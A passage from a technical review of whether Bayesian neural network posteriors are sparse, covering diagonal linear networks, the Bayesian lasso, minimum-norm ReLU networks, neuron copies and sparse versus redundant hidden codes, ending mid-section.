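If the weights have standard deviation $s$ instead of 1, the coefficients are multiplied by $s^D$. Fitting a target of 1 is then like fitting a target of $s^{-D}$ with weights of standard deviation 1, so making the prior weights smaller has a similar effect to making the target larger.

For large values, the density of a product of $D$ standard Gaussians falls roughly like $\exp(-\tfrac{D}{2}|b|^{2/D})$. The exponent acts as a price for reaching the target:

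- At depth 1, the price grows with the square of $b$, so two halves cost less than one whole. Samples cluster around the equal split.
- At depth 2, the price is proportional to $|b|$, so all splits between 0 and the target cost the same. About 39% of samples are lopsided when the target is large.
- From depth 3 on, one large coefficient costs less than two halves. For a large enough target, nearly every sample puts almost everything on one coefficient.

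Depth 3 can therefore be enough if the weights are small compared with the true coefficient, though the preference for sparsity grows gradually as the weights shrink. At depth 3, the exponential factor favours a single coefficient over the equal split by about 1.5 to 1 when the weights have standard deviation 1, and by about 5 to 1 when they have standard deviation 0.5. A replication would have to vary both depth and weight variance, since either one alone could make the samples look sparse or dense.

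The answer also changes if each coefficient is a single weight raised to the power $D$, with its sign kept, instead of a product of $D$ independent weights. *On Stein's method for products of normal random variables* points out that the power has a stronger peak at zero and a heavier tail than the product. In the two-coefficient example at depth 2, using the power would raise the share of lopsided samples from 32% to about 40%.

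### The most probable weights are sparse at depth 2

The most probable interpolating weights are those with the smallest sum of squares. A chain of $D$ weights that produces a given coefficient $b$ has the smallest sum of squares when every weight has size $|b|^{1/D}$. The negative log-density of the chain is then $\tfrac{D}{2}|b|^{2/D}$, up to a constant.

At depth 1 the penalty is squared, as in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but doesn't set them to zero. At depth 2 it is proportional to $|b|$, as in the lasso, a standard method for sparse regression. With $n$ training examples, there is always a lasso-type interpolating solution with at most $n$ nonzero coefficients, however many inputs there are. Greater depth brings the penalty closer to a count of nonzero coefficients.

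In the example with $b_1+b_2=1$, every split between 0 and 1 has the same penalty at depth 2, because $|b_1|+|b_2|=1$. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) breaks this tie, and the most probable network then has $b_1$ exactly zero and $b_2$ about 0.91. The posterior changes only slightly, so a sampled network is still lopsided only about a third of the time. The most probable weights are sparse because the penalty has a corner at zero. Whether a sample is sparse depends on how much probability lies near that corner, and at depth 2 there is not much.

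Statisticians have deliberately used similar products as priors. *Neuronized Priors for Bayesian Sparse Linear Regression* (2018) writes each coefficient as $T(\alpha-\alpha_0)\,w$, with a fixed function $T$, and gives methods for sampling and for finding the most probable solution. If $T(z)=z$ and $\alpha_0=0$, this is the diagonal network of depth 2. If $T$ is the ReLU, the coefficient is exactly zero whenever $\alpha$ falls below $\alpha_0$. This small change can give samples exact zeros, which adding depth does not.

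### The Bayesian lasso

Regression theory has a rigorous example of a posterior that isn't sparse even though its mode is. The lasso solution is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\lambda|b|}$. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, 2014) asked whether the full posterior recovers a sparse vector as well as its mode does.

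They studied a model with $n$ coefficients, each observed once with standard Gaussian noise. The usual choice of $\lambda$ for the lasso is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. With this choice, the lasso's distance from the truth is of order $\sqrt{s\ln n}$ when $s$ of the true coefficients are nonzero. But when all the true coefficients are zero, the posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt n/\lambda$ from the truth. Ignoring constant factors, this distance is about 23 for $n=10{,}000$, while $\sqrt{s\ln n}$ is about 3 for $s=1$.

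The posterior does badly because it gives each coefficient a typical size of about $1/\lambda$, and $n$ coefficients of that size form a vector of length about $\sqrt n/\lambda$. A much larger $\lambda$ would fix this but would also shrink the truly nonzero coefficients. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode, not to its Bayesian interpretation.

This theorem doesn't directly cover diagonal networks, because its observations are noisy and the Laplace density is finite at zero, whereas $K_0$ is infinite there. The two priors are closely related, however, since a coefficient that is the sum of two depth-2 products, $w_1w_2+w_3w_4$, has exactly a Laplace prior.

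Some continuous priors avoid this failure. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) shows that the posteriors of several of them, including the horseshoe and the normal-gamma prior, concentrate around the truth at the correct rate. The prior on the depth-2 product $w_1w_2$ is a normal-gamma prior, because the product is Gaussian with variance $w_2^2$ given $w_2$, and $w_2^2$ follows a gamma distribution.

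But a prior that stays fixed as the number of coefficients grows can't achieve this rate. With a fixed prior, each truly zero coefficient keeps the same average squared size in the posterior, so the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. The prior has to put more probability near zero as that number rises, and adding layers to a diagonal network does this. In the noisy model above, with standard Gaussian weights, each layer eventually reduces the average squared size of a truly zero coefficient by about a fifth. By this rough calculation, a tenfold increase in irrelevant inputs requires about ten more layers to keep the total error the same. The required depth therefore depends on the number of inputs, which Buzaglo and colleagues don't report.

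### Depth without the diagonal structure

In a fully connected linear network, every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the previous one. Such a network also computes $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$, but depth does not tend to make $\theta$ sparse. Hanin and Zlokapa solved this case exactly in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022), for networks with one output, Gaussian weights and training data that the network fits perfectly.

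The prior over $\theta$ is the same in every direction, because rotating the inputs only rotates the first layer's weights, and their Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation. The training data fix the part of $\theta$ in the directions spanned by the training inputs, which is $\theta_*$, the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The remaining part, $\theta_\perp$, points in a uniformly random direction at right angles to the training inputs, and only its length depends on the training data and the architecture. The average prediction is therefore that of $\theta_*$ at every depth. If the training data require $b_1+b_2=1$, $\theta_*$ is the equal split $b_1=b_2=1/2$.

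Depth does help the network to find the right length. As (depth × number of examples)/width grows, the squared length of $\theta_\perp$ approaches

$$\|\theta_*\|^2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs, 100 examples and a single nonzero true coefficient equal to 1. $\theta_*$ has a squared length of about 0.1 and gives the relevant input a coefficient of only about 0.1. A very deep sample adds a random component with a squared length of about 0.9, spread over 900 dimensions. The sample's total length is then about the same as the true coefficient vector's, but its expected squared error on new inputs is about 1.8, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Depth can favour low rank in networks with many outputs, but that doesn't select individual inputs either.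 In the diagonal network, sparsity comes from combining depth with a separate chain for each input.

### Heavy tails in wide networks

The outputs and hidden neurons of deep random nonlinear networks also have heavy-tailed priors, but this effect is considerably weaker in wide networks. It is therefore limited evidence that depth produces sparsity more generally.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact Marginal Prior Distributions of Finite Bayesian Neural Networks*, derived the exact prior of the output for a single input. For deep linear networks, it belongs to the same family of functions as the density of a product of Gaussians. If all hidden layers have width $N$ and there are $D$ layers of weights, the kurtosis of the output works out at

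$$3\left(1+\frac{2}{N}\right)^{D-1}.$$

With width $N=1$, the kurtosis of each coefficient is $3^D$ at depth $D$, as in a diagonal network, where each coefficient is a chain of width one. With $N=100$ and ten layers, the kurtosis is only about 3.6, close to the Gaussian value of 3. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) likewise finds that the outputs of ReLU networks become more heavy-tailed with depth and more Gaussian with width.

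Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied hidden neurons in networks with Gaussian weights and activation functions such as the ReLU. They proved that the probability that a neuron in layer $\ell$ exceeds a large value $u$ falls off like $\exp(-u^{2/\ell}/K)$ for some constant $K$. The tail is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier after that. They also sampled 100,000 weight settings for a 100-layer ReLU network, and the tails grew heavier with depth as predicted.

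Vladimirova and colleagues interpret this as an approximate penalty of $|u|^{2/\ell}$ on the value $u$ of each neuron in layer $\ell$, which would act like the lasso in the second layer and favour sparsity more strongly in deeper ones. The penalty resembles the one in the diagonal network and, like it, describes only a most probable setting, here of the neurons' values. They leave open what happens in the full posterior and how the neurons in a layer depend on each other.

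That dependence matters a great deal for sparsity, because the sums in a layer share a variance. Given the previous layer's activities, the weighted sums entering the next layer are independent draws from a single Gaussian, whose variance depends on the length of the previous layer's activity vector. If we draw one network from the prior and give it one input, the sums across a wide layer therefore look Gaussian at any depth. The heavy tail appears only when we compare different networks, since the variance differs between them.

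In their proof, Vladimirova and colleagues show that powers of the activities of two neurons in the same layer never have a negative covariance, so the neurons tend to be large or small together. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) likewise writes the prior over a deep ReLU network's output vector as a Gaussian with a random overall scale. A shared scale makes the whole layer large or small, whereas sparsity requires some neurons to be large while the others stay small. In a diagonal network, each coefficient has its own random scale, so a single draw can contain a few large coefficients and many negligible ones.

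## Is a typical sample as sparse as the most probable network?

In a diagonal network of depth 2, the most probable weights produce a sparse predictor, while most samples do not. Counting active neurons allows the same comparison in a two-layer ReLU network. Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable interpolating network has the smallest sum of squared weights, and at least one such network always has few active neurons. Typical samples of a linear network clearly lack this sparsity, but the evidence for ReLU networks is more mixed.

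### Why the smallest-norm network needs few neurons

Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the function, but it does change the sum of squares. For any neuron,

$$\tfrac12\left(\|w_i\|^2 + a_i^2\right) \ge |a_i|\,\|w_i\|,$$

with equality when $|a_i| = \|w_i\|$. A smallest-norm network therefore balances the incoming and outgoing weights of every neuron, and half its sum of squares equals $\sum_i |a_i|\|w_i\|$. The squared penalty on the weights has become a sum of absolute values, one per neuron, as in the lasso. The same step turns squared weight decay on a diagonal network of depth 2 into the lasso, which *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) traces to several papers, the earliest by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2015.

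A sum of absolute values limits the number of active neurons. Suppose a network fits $n$ examples with more than $n$ active neurons. The neurons' activities on the training inputs form more than $n$ vectors of length $n$, so they are linearly dependent. One can therefore raise some neurons' contributions and lower others without changing any training output. Either this change or its reverse doesn't increase the sum, so one can continue in that direction until some contribution reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most $n$ active neurons.

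Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, credit Parhi and Nowak with showing that such a solution exists even when the network's width is unlimited. They also stress that other solutions with the same penalty can have arbitrarily many active neurons.

These ties are easiest to see with one input, where the network's graph is a chain of straight segments. Each neuron adds one kink, and $|a_i w_i|$ is the change of slope there. Savarese and colleagues showed in 2019 that minimising the penalty means minimising the total change of slope. For example, a single neuron, $2\sigma(x-1.5)$, fits the four data points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Two neurons also fit them, with $\sigma(x-1)+\sigma(x-2)$. So do ten neurons that each change the slope by 0.2, as long as their kinks lie between 1 and 2 and average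 1.5. The total change of slope is 2 in every case, so a penalty that leaves out the biases doesn't favour one neuron over ten.

To break such ties, Nakhleh and Nowak replace each absolute value by its $q$-th power, with $q$ below 1. With $q = 1/2$, the three networks have penalties of 1.4, 2 and 4.5. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for small enough $q$, the interpolating network with the smallest penalty is a sparsest one. With more than one input, "sparsest" means the fewest nonzero incoming weights and biases among the active neurons. Under the ordinary squared penalty, the most probable network can be sparse but need not be.

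### An exact count

A small linear network shows how samples can differ from the smallest-norm solution. It has one input and $N$ hidden neurons, so it computes $f(x) = (a_1w_1 + \dots + a_Nw_N)\,x$. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability under the prior, and the network fits the data only if the products $a_iw_i$ sum to 1.

Of the nine possible pairs $(a_i, w_i)$, two have the product 1, two have the product −1 and five have the product 0. With $N = 3$, the sum can equal 1 in two ways:

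- One product is 1 and two are 0, which gives $3\cdot 2\cdot 5^2 = 150$ weight settings.
- Two products are 1 and one is −1, which gives $3\cdot 2^3 = 24$ weight settings.

So 150 of the 174 fitting networks, or 86%, use a single neuron. This looks like a preference for sparsity, but it disappears as the network widens:

| Width $N$ | Fitting networks with one nonzero product | Mean number of nonzero products, fitting networks | Mean number, prior |
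|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | about $2\times10^{-21}$% | 44.2 | 44.4 |

With $N = 10$, 586,488,100 networks fit the data, about 17% of all weight settings. Most of them have three nonzero products (38%) or five (43%). Conditioning on the data triples the share of networks with exactly one nonzero product, from 2.2% in the prior to 6.7%, but barely changes the average number of neurons in use.

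The smallest-norm networks are much rarer still. They have only two nonzero weights, both in the same neuron. Only 20 of the 586 million fitting networks with $N = 10$ have this form. A typical fitting network has about 13 nonzero weights out of 20, practically the same as in the prior, so it is sparse in neither its weights nor its neurons.

Dense networks are more probable in total because there are more of them. Two surplus neurons cancel if their products are 1 and −1, which happens with probability 8/81 for a given pair. Both products are zero with probability 25/81, about three times as high. But a wide network has so many pairs that some will nearly always have nonzero products that cancel.

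### Weights that keep their prior distribution

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) studied the same linear network with Gaussian weights. They found that each weight's posterior approaches its prior as the network widens, an effect they call prior conformity.

If the weights are standard Gaussians and the products must add up to 1, symmetry makes the average of each product $1/N$. The two weights of a neuron therefore have a covariance of 0.1 at width 10 and 0.01 at width 100. The variance of each weight works out at 0.91 at width 10 and 0.99 at width 100, against 1 in the prior. (The gap shrinks like $1/N$, more slowly than the $1/N^2$ that Kobialka and colleagues state.)

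The sum of all squared weights is then about 18 at width 10 and 198 at width 100. The smallest possible value is 2 at any width, so typical samples get further from the smallest-norm networks as the width grows.

For nonlinear networks, Kobialka and colleagues approximate the posterior near a well-fitting network with a Gaussian. Its variance equals the prior variance in every direction where small weight changes leave all training outputs unchanged. With one output and $n$ examples, the data can constrain at most $n$ directions. The image network with 78,500 weights, trained on 1,000 examples, would therefore keep its full prior variance in at least 77,500 directions. The approximation treats the outputs as nearly linear in the weights, so it gives little information about large weight changes, such as those that make a neuron inactive.

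### The experiments with up to ten million samples

To see the posterior of practical networks, Kobialka and colleagues ran many Markov chains, which are sequences of weight settings whose long-run distribution is the posterior. They started each chain from a trained network. Their largest runs used fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons and standard benchmark data:

| Data | Examples | Chains | Samples in total |
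|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil (regression) | 1,503 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Ionosphere (classification) | 351 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Bike sharing (regression) | 17,379 | 1,000 | 1 million |

They also drew a million samples from a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 8 million from a network with one small hidden layer on the airfoil data.

The small network had posteriors with several separate peaks and strong patterns between pairs of weights. In the larger networks, the weights between hidden layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior. The distributions of the first- and last-layer weights either had several peaks or were much narrower than the prior.

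These networks predicted well, so the resemblance to the prior doesn't mean that the data had no effect on them. On the airfoil task, ten chains had a test error of 0.14, while 125 separately trained networks, which took about the same computing time, had an error of 0.29. The weights also remained correlated in complicated ways, and a weight's own distribution can look like the prior even if the weights jointly encode a precise function.

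A typical sample fairly clearly doesn't have sparse weights, at least between the hidden layers. If most of those weights were negligible, their distributions would have a tall spike at zero, which a Gaussian doesn't have.

The implications for neuron sparsity are less direct. A silent neuron's incoming weights follow the prior because nothing depends on them, so we would expect prior-like incoming weights if many neurons were silent. The outgoing weights are more informative. They silence a neuron between two hidden layers only if all 16 are small, so if many neurons were silent in this way, the distribution of weights in the middle layers would again have a spike at zero. But these networks have biases, and a strongly negative bias can switch a neuron off without any small weights.

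Kobialka and colleagues also looked for redundant neurons in networks with one hidden layer. In each sample, they grouped neurons with similar activities and tested whether shifting outgoing weight between them changed the output. Redundant groups became more common as the network widened and eventually appeared in nearly every sample. This suggests that several neurons often share a task that one could do alone. But the researchers excluded dead and constant neurons first, so their analysis doesn't show how many neurons were unused.

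### How copies share the work of one neuron

If a wide network contains several copies of a neuron that one copy could replace, the neuron's output could be split evenly among them or come almost entirely from one. Suppose copy $m$ has all its weights, incoming and outgoing, equal to $\sqrt{c_m}$ times those of the original. Its output and its sum of squared weights are then both $c_m$ times the original's. As long as the shares $c_m$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, neither the network's function nor its norm changes. All splits are therefore equally probable as individual weight settings, and only volume can favour some over others.

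Kobialka and colleagues derive that, close to the smallest-norm set, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(d+1)/2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The larger its parameter, the more equal the shares tend to be.

With $d = 9$ and ten copies, the parameter is 5. Each copy's share averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and falls below 0.01 in only about 0.013% of samples, so practically every copy contributes.

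Drawing each copy's ten weights from the Gaussian prior and dividing their sum of squares by the total for all copies gives exactly the same distribution. The prior therefore determines how the computation needed to fit the data is divided among the copies.

The derivation has a weak point in how it calculates the volume around the smallest-norm set. On the set itself, Kobialka and colleagues get a parameter of only 1/2, and a given copy's share would then be below 0.01 in 23% of samples. They get the larger parameter by including the volume around the set. If a neuron's weight vector may deviate by a fixed small angle, a long vector has more room than a short one, which favours copies with substantial shares. If it may deviate by a fixed small distance, the room is the same for all lengths and the parameter stays at 1/2. They define the neighbourhood by distance but appear to calculate its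 volume as if it were defined by angle.

A separate calculation nevertheless supports nearly equal shares when all copies have the same incoming direction. If the prior standard deviation $s$ is small, the prior density of a copy's contribution $c = |a|\,\|w\|$ is roughly proportional to

$$c^{\,d/2-1}\,e^{-c/s^2}.$$

When the contributions have a fixed sum, the exponential factors multiply to the same number for every split, so the smallest-norm penalty doesn't favour any split over another. The remaining factors give a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $d/2$. For nine inputs this is 4.5, close to the value of 5 above.

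This formula also explains the difference from the diagonal network, where each neuron has a single input. With $d = 1$ the power of $c$ is −1/2, so small contributions are common. If two copies share a large target, the smaller contribution is at most a tenth of the larger in 39% of samples, as in the diagonal network of depth 2. With $d = 9$ the power is 3.5, and this happens in only 0.2% of samples. The most probable weights have the same lasso-type penalty for both values of $d$, but with more incoming weights per neuron, a sample is less likely to include a copy that contributes almost nothing.

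*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) tested the Dirichlet distribution by sampling. A teacher with five inputs and five ReLU neurons generated between 64 and 16,384 noisy examples, and the students had 5, 10, 20 or 40 neurons. Rügamer matched each student neuron to the teacher neuron with the most similar direction, which produced groups of 2 to 14 copies. The shares closely followed the predicted Dirichlet distribution, with parameter 3. The average share in a group of $k$ copies was also $1/k$, as predicted, but this is weak evidence because any split that treats all copies alike has the same average.

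These samples come from chains that Rügamer started at optimised networks, close to the set that the theory describes. A copy can switch to another teacher neuron only after its share passes through zero, and his chains rarely rearranged their neurons (less than one expected switch per chain). So the experiment supports the Dirichlet distribution near the starting points, but it doesn't show whether most of the posterior lies there.

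### Most of the posterior can lie elsewhere

Kobialka and colleagues restrict this analysis to networks of high likelihood and nearly minimal norm because they consider the full posterior intractable. They say the posterior plausibly puts substantial probability near the networks of smallest norm, but another theorem in the paper casts doubt on this for wide networks.

The theorem concerns the balance between incoming and outgoing weights. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, with $d$ inputs and one output, multiplying the incoming weights by a factor slightly above 1 and dividing the outgoing weight by it leaves the fit unchanged. The incoming side gains volume in $d$ dimensions and the outgoing side loses it in one. In the posterior, the prior's preference for small weights has to offset this gain exactly, which requires

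$$\mathbb{E}\|w_i\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,a_i^2 = (d-1)\,s^2.$$

This holds for any training data and any width. In a smallest-norm network, the two terms on the left are equal for every neuron. With nine inputs and standard Gaussian weights, the posterior averages of these terms differ by 8. The squared incoming weights of a network with 100 hidden neurons therefore add up to at least 800 on average, while the smallest possible norm doesn't grow with width. If the prior variance stays fixed, typical samples of a wide network can't lie close to the smallest-norm set. If the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, this lower bound on the total stays constant, so the argument no longer rules out typical samples close to that set.

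When the weights are far from the smallest-norm set, a surplus neuron can have an outgoing weight near zero and arbitrary incoming weights instead of being a copy of another neuron. As with discrete weights, silencing a neuron this way constrains the weights much less than making it match another one. The Dirichlet distribution excludes this possibility by construction, since a copy with a tiny share must have tiny incoming weights that point in the right direction.

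### Cancellation in linear and ReLU networks

The exact count above makes dense samples look more inevitable than they are, because cancellation is unusually easy in a linear network, where only the total of the neurons' contributions matters. With ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and each weight again equal to −1, 0 or 1, the neurons together have to satisfy ten equations to compute a given linear function, such as one with coefficients of 1 and −1. A random network does this with a probability of about $6\times10^{-13}$, however many neurons are active.

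The prior probability of at most two nonzero outgoing weights is $4\times10^{-44}$, as before. Dividing it by $6\times10^{-13}$ gives an upper bound of about $7\times10^{-32}$ on the posterior probability. So even if the data determine the linear function completely, practically every sample uses far more neurons than the function needs.

ReLU neurons can't cancel this way. Each has a kink along the flat boundary where its weighted sum is zero. Near a typical point of that boundary, all neurons with other boundaries are linear, so no combination of them can remove the kink. Rügamer uses this to argue that a student whose output matches the teacher's on every input contains only silent neurons and copies of the teacher's neurons.

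This is slightly too strong for samples, which can also contain pairs of neurons that cancel because they have equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The smallest-norm condition rules out such pairs, since they increase the norm without improving the fit.

Cancelling pairs are improbable, though, because all their incoming weights have to match. Each additional pair lowers the probability of a ReLU network further, whereas in a linear network the probability is lowered only once for all the neurons together. The finding that linear samples are dense therefore doesn't apply to ReLU networks with many inputs and enough data to determine where every kink is.

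With few examples, surplus neurons can stay active without cancelling exactly. Between these two extremes, the number of active neurons has to be measured. Neither Kobialka and colleagues nor Rügamer removed neurons from their samples to see which ones were necessary for the function.

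## When do the hidden neurons of a sampled network form a sparse code?

A hidden neuron can be active without carrying any information about the task, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky (*Nature Communications*, 2025) asked which neurons in a posterior sample respond differently to different classes. They found that this depends on the activation function. In linear networks all neurons carry information about the classes, in sigmoidal networks large groups of neurons share each pattern of responses to the classes, and in ReLU networks a handful of neurons carry nearly all the class information.

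### A prior with very small outgoing weights

With one hidden layer and one output, their network computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,w_i\cdot x,$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's weighted sum and $\phi$ is the activation function. The incoming weights have a standard Gaussian prior. Dividing the output by $N$ is the feature-learning scaling, while lazy scaling divides it by $\sqrt N$.

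Dividing by $N$ would achieve little by itself, because the outgoing weights $a_i$ (or readout weights) could grow to compensate. With a fixed prior variance, their size in the posterior does grow with the number of training examples $P$. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky prevent this by shrinking the prior variance of $a_i$ as $P$ grows, to $1/P$ for one hidden layer. With $L$ hidden layers, they use $1/P^{1/L}$ for linear and ReLU networks, and $1/P$ for sigmoidal networks of any depth. The prior therefore depends on the size of the training set, which is unusual.

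Both changes amount to a prior with much smaller outgoing weights. If we absorb the division into the weights, the prior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt N$ under lazy scaling and $1/(N\sqrt P)$ here. For $N = P = 500$, the second is 500 times smaller. The sparse codes below arise under this prior and may not arise under a uniform prior or a Gaussian one with larger weights.

In the theory, the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples go to infinity together, while the number of layers and outputs stays fixed. The theory describes interpolating networks, which correspond to the limit of zero temperature. Temperature is the amount of training error that the posterior allows. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled at a small positive temperature, which at width 500 allows a typical error of about 0.0004 per example.

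Their derivation replaces integrals over many variables with the value at a stationary point, a step they acknowledge is not valid in general. For linear networks, they also derived the results another way, and the two derivations agreed once the prior variance shrank as described. For the nonlinear networks, the main evidence is that the theory matches the samples.

### Linear networks spread the task over all neurons

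Without a nonlinearity, the outgoing weights have a Gaussian posterior centred on zero. Given a neuron's outgoing weight, its activity on the training inputs has a mean proportional to that weight times the targets. Every neuron therefore responds to every class with varying strength, which is an analog code.

With one output, a neuron's average contribution is proportional to $a_i^2$. Since the $a_i$ are Gaussian, about 12% of the neurons supply half of the output. The contributions are somewhat uneven, but no small group of neurons stands out, and the weights keep changing as the sampler runs.

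The hidden layer clearly adapts to the task, but the average prediction is the same as that of a network with random hidden features, and only the variation in predictions between samples shrinks. So strong feature learning doesn't imply a sparse code or a different average function.

### Sigmoidal networks share each code among many neurons

The sigmoidal activation function used here rises from 0 to 1, so a single neuron can contribute at most $a_i/N$ to the output. In a network of width 500, one neuron alone would need an outgoing weight of 500 to produce an output of 1. If 250 neurons contribute equally, each needs a weight of only 2, and the sum of squared weights falls from 250,000 to 1,000. A Gaussian prior therefore strongly favours spreading the output across many neurons.

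In the theory, the outgoing weights take only a few distinct values, and a sizeable fraction of the neurons has each value. All neurons with the same value share a code, apart from random fluctuations in their activity, so the coding is redundant.

The main toy task has 500 mutually orthogonal inputs with random labels from three classes, in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The network has one output per class, with one target value for the correct class and a lower one for the others. With targets of 1 and 0.5, most hidden neurons in the sampled network of width 500 were active for exactly two classes (codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, where 1 marks a class that activates the neuron). The rest, a small fraction, were active for all three (1-1-1).

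The theory also has solutions with only three codes, but they are less probable, so the posterior doesn't minimise the number of codes. The set of codes also depends on the number used as the label for "not this class". As van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised this number from 0.1 to 0.5, the network went from six codes to four, then three, then four again. Codes appear only when the temperature is low enough. They were absent at a temperature of 0.08, in the theory's rescaled units, and present at 0.07.

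### ReLU networks rely on a few outliers

A ReLU neuron has no upper limit on its activity, so a single neuron can code for a whole class. In the theory, a fixed number of outlier neurons have activities and outgoing weights of order $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the network's width. Their product is of order $N$, which cancels the division by $N$ in the output. At width 500, for example, an activity of 22.4 and an outgoing weight of 22.4 give an output of about 1.

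The other neurons, which form the bulk, have activities and outgoing weights of order one. They all have the same outgoing weights and the same distribution of activities. This shared code can't separate the classes, so the outliers have to separate them.

On the three-class toy task, now with targets of 1 and −0.5, the samples had three outliers among 500 neurons. Each outlier responded to one class, with a positive outgoing weight to that class's output and negative weights to the others. The other neurons' responses depended little on the class. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons had three outliers in each layer, but the other neurons in its second layer also responded weakly to the task.

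Although this code is sparse, the bulk neurons are still active and their weights are not near zero. Removing one changes the output by order $1/N$, so whether it counts as relevant depends on the threshold. Indirect evidence suggests that the bulk matters little on real images. For the MNIST handwritten digits, van Meegen and Sompolinsky left the bulk out of the theoretical prediction, which still closely matched the sampled networks. They don't report removing the bulk from the samples themselves, which would test neuron sparsity directly.

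### Neurons that keep their roles

Hidden neurons are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be an outlier under the full posterior. But in the ReLU samples, no outlier swapped roles with a bulk neuron while the sampler ran. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this permutation symmetry breaking. The posterior splits into regions that differ only in which neuron has which role, and high barriers separate these regions.

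The outgoing weights also froze in the sigmoidal networks. But with two hidden layers, individual neurons in the first sigmoidal layer changed their codes during sampling. The set of codes stayed the same, and reordering the neurons recovered the original pattern. In two-layer ReLU networks, neurons in both layers kept fixed roles.

A sampler that stays in one region represents the code correctly if the other regions are only reordered copies of it. It could misrepresent the code if the number of outliers differs between regions.

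### What the experiments covered

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled all these networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. The main runs were:

| Activation | Task | Hidden layers × width | Training inputs | Code on training inputs | Code on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Toy | 2 × 200 | 200 | Analog | Random labels |
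| Linear | MNIST digits 0, 1, 2 | 2 × 100 | 100 | Analog | Persisted |
| Sigmoidal | Toy | 1 × 500 | 500 | Redundant | Random labels |
| Sigmoidal | MNIST digits 0, 1, 2 | 1 × 100 | 100 | Redundant | Persisted, with exceptions |
| Sigmoidal | CIFAR10, three classes | 1 × 100 | 100 | Redundant | Lost |
| Sigmoidal | CIFAR10, all ten classes | 2 × 1,000 | 50,000 | Redundant | Persisted in part |
| ReLU | Toy | 1 × 500 | 500 | Sparse, 3 outliers | Random labels |
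| ReLU | MNIST digits 0, 1, 2 | 1 × 100 | 100 | Sparse, 3 outliers | Persisted |

On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the sigmoidal network trained on 100 images from three classes had a clear code on the training inputs. Its predictions on new images were almost random, so a clear code on the training set does not indicate that the network generalises. With all 50,000 training images, accuracy reached 45%. Neither CIFAR10 run used ReLU neurons, so the sparse code has been tested only on the toy task and three digits.

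On MNIST, the sampled networks had lower errors than a Gaussian process, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide network with random features. Most of the gain came from smaller differences between samples. The average prediction was not significantly better, even for ReLU networks with three outliers. The sparse code therefore mostly describes how the network computes the function and has little effect on the average function.

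Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also ran gradient ascent on the log posterior without noise. Their main text reports that this also leads to sparse or redundant codes. In the appendix, sigmoidal networks reached the same code as with noise, apart from a few deviating neurons in some runs, but ReLU networks ended up less sparse than the sampled ones from every starting point tried.

### Similarity matrices hide the code

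A sparse code and a redundant code can produce the same pattern in a layer's kernel, its matrix of similarities between inputs, as the earlier two-class example showed. The overall scale can also match if the sparse code's active neurons have activities as large as the outliers'. For example, if one ReLU neuron of 500 responds to a class with activity $\sqrt{500}$ and the rest are silent, the kernel entry for two inputs from that class is $500/500 = 1$, the same as when all 500 neurons respond with activity 1.

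The kernel depends only on the lengths of the activity vectors and the angles between them, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. But such a rotation can turn one strongly active neuron into hundreds of weakly active ones.

The same problem affects evidence from neural collapse, the common finding that a trained classifier's last-layer activities are nearly identical for all inputs from a class and that the class averages are equally far apart. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that the average activities in both their sigmoidal and ReLU networks have this geometry. So neural collapse is compatible with both redundant and sparse coding, and one has to look at individual neurons to tell them apart.

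### Why lazy scaling gives neither code

Under lazy scaling, a network can usually fit the data with small adjustments to random features, so no neuron has to specialise. A rough calculation for a simpler version of the toy task shows how the scaling changes this. Suppose there are 500 orthogonal inputs, in two classes of 250 with targets 1 and −1, and 500 ReLU neurons. We can compare two ways to fit the labels by the negative natural logarithm of their probability, relative to what the prior would give if the network did not have to fit the labels.

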